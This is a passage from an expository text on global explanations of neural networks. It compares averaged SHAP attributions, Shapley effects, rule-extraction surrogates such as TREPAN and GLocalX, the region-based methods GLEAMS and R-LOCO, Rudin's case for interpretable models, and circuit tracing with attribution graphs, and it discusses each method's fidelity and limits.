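The average of each column is zero, and so is the average for C. This always happens with interventional values when the features are independent and the inputs explained have the same distribution as the background data. Each attribution measures a difference from the average, and those differences cancel over the population. An analyst who reported the signed average would conclude that no feature mattered.

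The usual remedy is to average the sizes and ignore the signs. This gives 0.35 for C and 0.25 each for A and B. The ranking is reasonable, but the numbers no longer show whether C helps or harms an application. They also do not show that A and B work only in combination, because the linear model 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.7C has the same averages.

Averages can also hide effects on small groups. If a feature has an attribution of 0.5 for one applicant in a hundred and zero for everyone else, its average is 0.005, and it will appear near the bottom of most charts even though it may have decided the outcome for those applicants.

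A chart that plots every attribution against the feature's value loses less information. C's points form two tight groups, one at 0.35 for applicants who have C and one at −0.35 for those who do not. Among applicants who have A, A's points split further, into 0.375 and 0.125, so something else in the application must change A's effect. The analyst can then colour the points according to the other features to find that B is responsible.

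Another option is to define importance globally from the start. Amoukou and Brunel describe *Shapley effects*, which use the Shapley formula to divide up the variance of the output instead of a single score. The value of a set of features is the share of the variance it explains. Adding a feature never lowers this share, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. In the example network, C accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance and A and B for about 30 per cent each. These shares have a clear meaning for the whole population, but they too omit the direction of each feature's effect, and the Shapley formula again splits the joint effect of A and B equally between them.

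Readers sometimes treat a summary of a model as a fact about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked through more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. In 42 per cent of these, researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as that a factor had a positive effect on customers or mattered more than another. The count includes papers that relied on explanations of single predictions, so it does not measure how often people misread averages in particular.

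Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such conclusions would be reliable. They generated data in which the true relationship was linear, trained accurate models on the data, and compared the explanations with the true effects. The explanations often had the wrong sign or ranking, and they matched the true effects less well as the number of features increased.

For SHAP, part of the reason is that an attribution depends on the difference between the feature's value and its average. The earlier column adds 3 points per unit and has an average of zero, so a value of −1 gets an attribution of −3. Someone could wrongly take the minus sign to mean that raising the column lowers the output. Dividing the attribution by the difference from the average gives the correct effect of 3, and Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped. But it cannot fix errors the model has learned, and they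 recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should test by other means.

### Imitating the network with rules

A global surrogate imitates the network over all its inputs, so it can predict outputs as well as rank features. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced an early method of this kind, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree has fewer training examples after each split, but TREPAN can generate as many new ones as it needs for the deeper branches because the network can label any input.

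For the example network, a tree could first test whether C holds and approve if it does. If not, it would test A and then B. This tree has four leaves and matches the network's decision for all eight applicants. For larger networks, one must usually choose between a short tree and an accurate one.

An analyst can also explain the whole model by merging local explanations, instead of starting from the network's outputs alone. GLocalX merges local decision rules step by step into broader ones. The table compares it with decision trees that imitate the network directly. It covers two neural networks, one that predicts income from census records and one that predicts reoffending from court records. Fidelity is the share of test cases for which the rules and the network give the same prediction.

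| Imitation | Income: fidelity | Income: rules | Reoffending: fidelity | Reoffending: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the local rules together | 0.880 | 6,838 | 0.627 | 1,515 |
| GLocalX | 0.912 | 5 | 0.759 | 3 |
| Small decision tree | 0.908 | 28 | 0.780 | 30 |
| Large decision tree | 0.917 | 1,068 | 0.789 | 1,014 |

Simply collecting all the local rules gave the longest account and the lowest fidelity, because rules that work near one input can be wrong or contradict one another elsewhere. Merging them made the account much shorter and more accurate. The large trees did only slightly better and needed about a thousand rules each.

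The income figures are less impressive than they look. About three-quarters of the people in these census records earn $50,000 or less, so a single rule predicting a low income for everyone would probably agree with the network at least that often. On the court records, GLocalX's three rules were wrong about the network's prediction in nearly a quarter of cases. A defendant using them to understand a particular prediction could not tell whether it was one of those cases.

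Müller and colleagues use a different method to merge attributions from methods such as LIME or KernelSHAP. For each class, it finds sets of features that are often important together and draws the smallest box around the inputs that share each set. A box is a rule such as "age between 30 and 40 and income between 20,000 and 35,000". The method subdivides any box that contains too many inputs from other classes, then selects a small number of boxes that cover the class.

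The method was tested on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each, and compared with selected anchors on F1, a score that combines precision with coverage. When both could use the same number of rules, the method had a higher average score on 13 datasets. With no limit on the number of anchors, the anchors did better on eight datasets, but they needed up to three times as many rules.

One result shows how much a reader still has to know to use such an account. For a network that predicts whether people will donate blood, the method returned two rules. The network predicts "no" if the amount donated so far is between 250 and 4,250. It predicts "yes" if that amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the last donation was between one and four months ago. Someone with an amount of 2,000 and a recent donation meets both rules, so the reader also needs to know which rule takes priority. Someone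 with an amount of 9,000 meets neither. (The boxes stop at the edge of the data on purpose, so that the rules make no claims about inputs unlike any that the method has seen.)

Merging can also destroy a guarantee that the local explanations had. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) starts with local explanations that are proved sufficient for a network's prediction. The networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and are simpler than most because they omit the non-linear steps between layers. The merged rules agreed with the network in 90.7 per cent of cases on the citation dataset Cora, using 77 rules, and in 99.9 per cent on PubMed, using 31. A competing method scored 78.6 and 69.7 per cent respectively and needed more rules on both datasets. But the merged rules are no longer proved sufficient, so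 even the 99.9 per cent is only a measurement on test cases.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

Two linear models can describe the example network, but a single one cannot. The score is exactly A + 0.7C when B holds and exactly 0.7C when it does not. This account covers every applicant, gives the score as well as the decision, and shows that A's effect depends on B.

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) automates this approach. It queries the network at points spread evenly over the whole input space and fits a linear model to the results. If the fit is poor, it splits the space into two cells along one feature and fits a linear model to each. It keeps splitting until the linear model in each cell explains more than 95 per cent of the variance or the cell contains too few points. To explain a new input, the user looks up its cell and reads off the coefficients, which requires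 no further queries. The cell's boundaries also show where the explanation applies, which LIME does not report.

To summarize the whole model, the method averages the absolute values of each feature's coefficients, giving larger cells more weight. Visani and colleagues ignore the signs because positive and negative coefficients could otherwise cancel. In the zigzag network, the slopes cancel completely, averaging zero even though their average absolute value is 1,024.

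The zigzag would need 1,024 cells, too many for a readable account. Rectangular cells also suit some networks badly. The function ReLU(A + B − 1) has only two linear pieces, but the border between them runs diagonally. In a grid of 100 cells covering the square, the border would still pass through ten of them. ReLU networks typically have borders at many angles, and the number of cells needed to follow them grows quickly with the number of features.

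The experiments are consistent with this. Visani and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on each of three datasets, of which the wine data had the fewest features. They then varied one feature at a time within the input's cell and measured how much the prediction changed. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and the sizes of the attributions.

| Data | LIME | SHAP | GLEAMS |
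|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| House prices | 0.63 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

On the house-price data, GLEAMS did worse than a random ranking would have. Visani and colleagues attribute the poor results to the larger number of features and expect more queries to help, but did not test this. They also do not report how closely the surrogate's outputs matched the networks' on these data, so its overall fidelity is unknown. On artificial functions made of rectangular linear pieces, which suit the method perfectly, the average R² was at least 0.98.

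Amoukou and Brunel group inputs by which features matter for their outputs instead of by where they lie in the input space. For each input, their method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the output can be predicted when one feature is unavailable. It then groups inputs with similar results and reports the group's average as the explanation of each member. It needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so an analyst who cannot query the network can still use it.

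They tested it on their function that switches between X₁ + X₂ and X₃ + X₄, and on two more complicated functions. The table shows what share of each input's active features the methods ranked at the top. In the last row, every input gets the same global importances.

| Method | Simple switch | Non-linear terms | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
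| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| One ranking for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The local methods did no better overall than a single ranking for everyone, which supports the earlier criticism that their attributions mix in behaviour from other parts of the model. But the test also penalises SHAP for correctly giving little credit to an active feature whose value is close to average.

The results depend heavily on the grouping. With the correct groups supplied in advance, R-LOCO found 100 per cent of the active features for the first two functions and 94 per cent for the third. Amoukou and Brunel also give a function on which the standard version fails. This function returns X₂ when X₁ is positive or zero and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The method uses squared errors, which are the same in both cases, so it cannot separate the two groups unless it also records the sign of each error.

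R-LOCO produces feature importances rather than predictions, so a user cannot calculate the model's output from its explanations. In tests with boosted trees on real data, removing the features R-LOCO ranked highest usually harmed the model's predictions more than removing the top features from other methods. Amoukou and Brunel leave the choice and refinement of regions as the main open problem.

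### Replacing the network

All these accounts can be wrong about the network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that this is a reason not to use a black box at all. An explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, so nobody can fully trust either the explanation or the model. If it agreed every time, it could replace the model. Rudin therefore recommended starting with a model that people can read.

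This would have little downside if readable models were as accurate as black boxes. Rudin argues that they often are when the data is a table whose columns have clear meanings. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. She also argues more generally that when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Ragodos and colleagues agree that some interpretable models now perform about as well as black boxes.

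Even a readable type of model can grow too large to understand. On the census data, a decision tree trained to predict income directly had 5,452 rules with nearly 17 conditions each. It was also only 81.3 per cent accurate, compared with 86.8 per cent for the neural network. Strictly limiting the tree's size might have made it more accurate as well as shorter, since very large trees tend to fit chance patterns in their training data. But finding the best small model can take far more computing time than training an ordinary one.

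The argument is weaker for images and text. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that almost no readable rule-based system suits these data, because they have too many possible features or the rules are not accurate enough.

For images, Rudin suggests building the readable part into a neural network. She points to a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as a particular species' head, and adding up the similarity scores. The user can see which comparisons counted and by how much. But ordinary network layers, which are still a black box, calculate the similarities, so the user may not know why two heads get a high similarity score. The score could depend on their shape, their colour or the lighting. For open-ended tasks such as answering questions in a chat, no readable model performs nearly as well as large language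 models.

Replacing the original network also leaves its past decisions unexplained and can change new ones. If a lender replaced the example network with a rule that approves only applicants who have C, it would now refuse someone with A and B but not C.

### Examining the internals

If researchers cannot replace a language model with an interpretable one, they can examine its internals. They first need better units of description than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition.

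In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained an additional network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to supply such units. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the ReLU-style blocks in every layer of a language model. It has millions of units, called features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them switched off at any one time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas.

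Replacing the original blocks with the transcoder produces a more readable version of the language model, but its fidelity was limited. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the readable version and the original agreed on the most likely next word, or piece of a word, for about half of the test prompts. This figure is not comparable with the 0.91 for the income rules, because the income question has only two possible answers, while a language model chooses among many thousands of words. But a version that disagrees with the original about half the time cannot serve as a description of the whole model.

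Ameisen and colleagues therefore explain one prompt at a time. They copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words, and add a correction wherever the readable version gives a different result from the original. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly. They use it to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final output.

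One of Anthropic's best-known graphs shows how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step and contributed to the answer "Austin". The researchers tested this on the original model by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Querying the model from outside could have shown that "Dallas" mattered to the answer, but not that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

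Even so, the graph is a local explanation, because its attention pattern and corrections are specific to a single prompt. It also doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, because it takes the attention pattern as given. The exact match with the original output is weaker evidence than it seems, since the corrections guarantee it even when the readable features account for little of the output, so a user has to check how much of the graph depends on the corrections. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

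The connections between the transcoder's features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide a global account. But many of them link features that are never active together, and so have no effect on any output. To find the connections that do have an effect, researchers have to measure which features are active together over a large collection of text. The account then depends on that collection, much as SHAP values depend on the background data.
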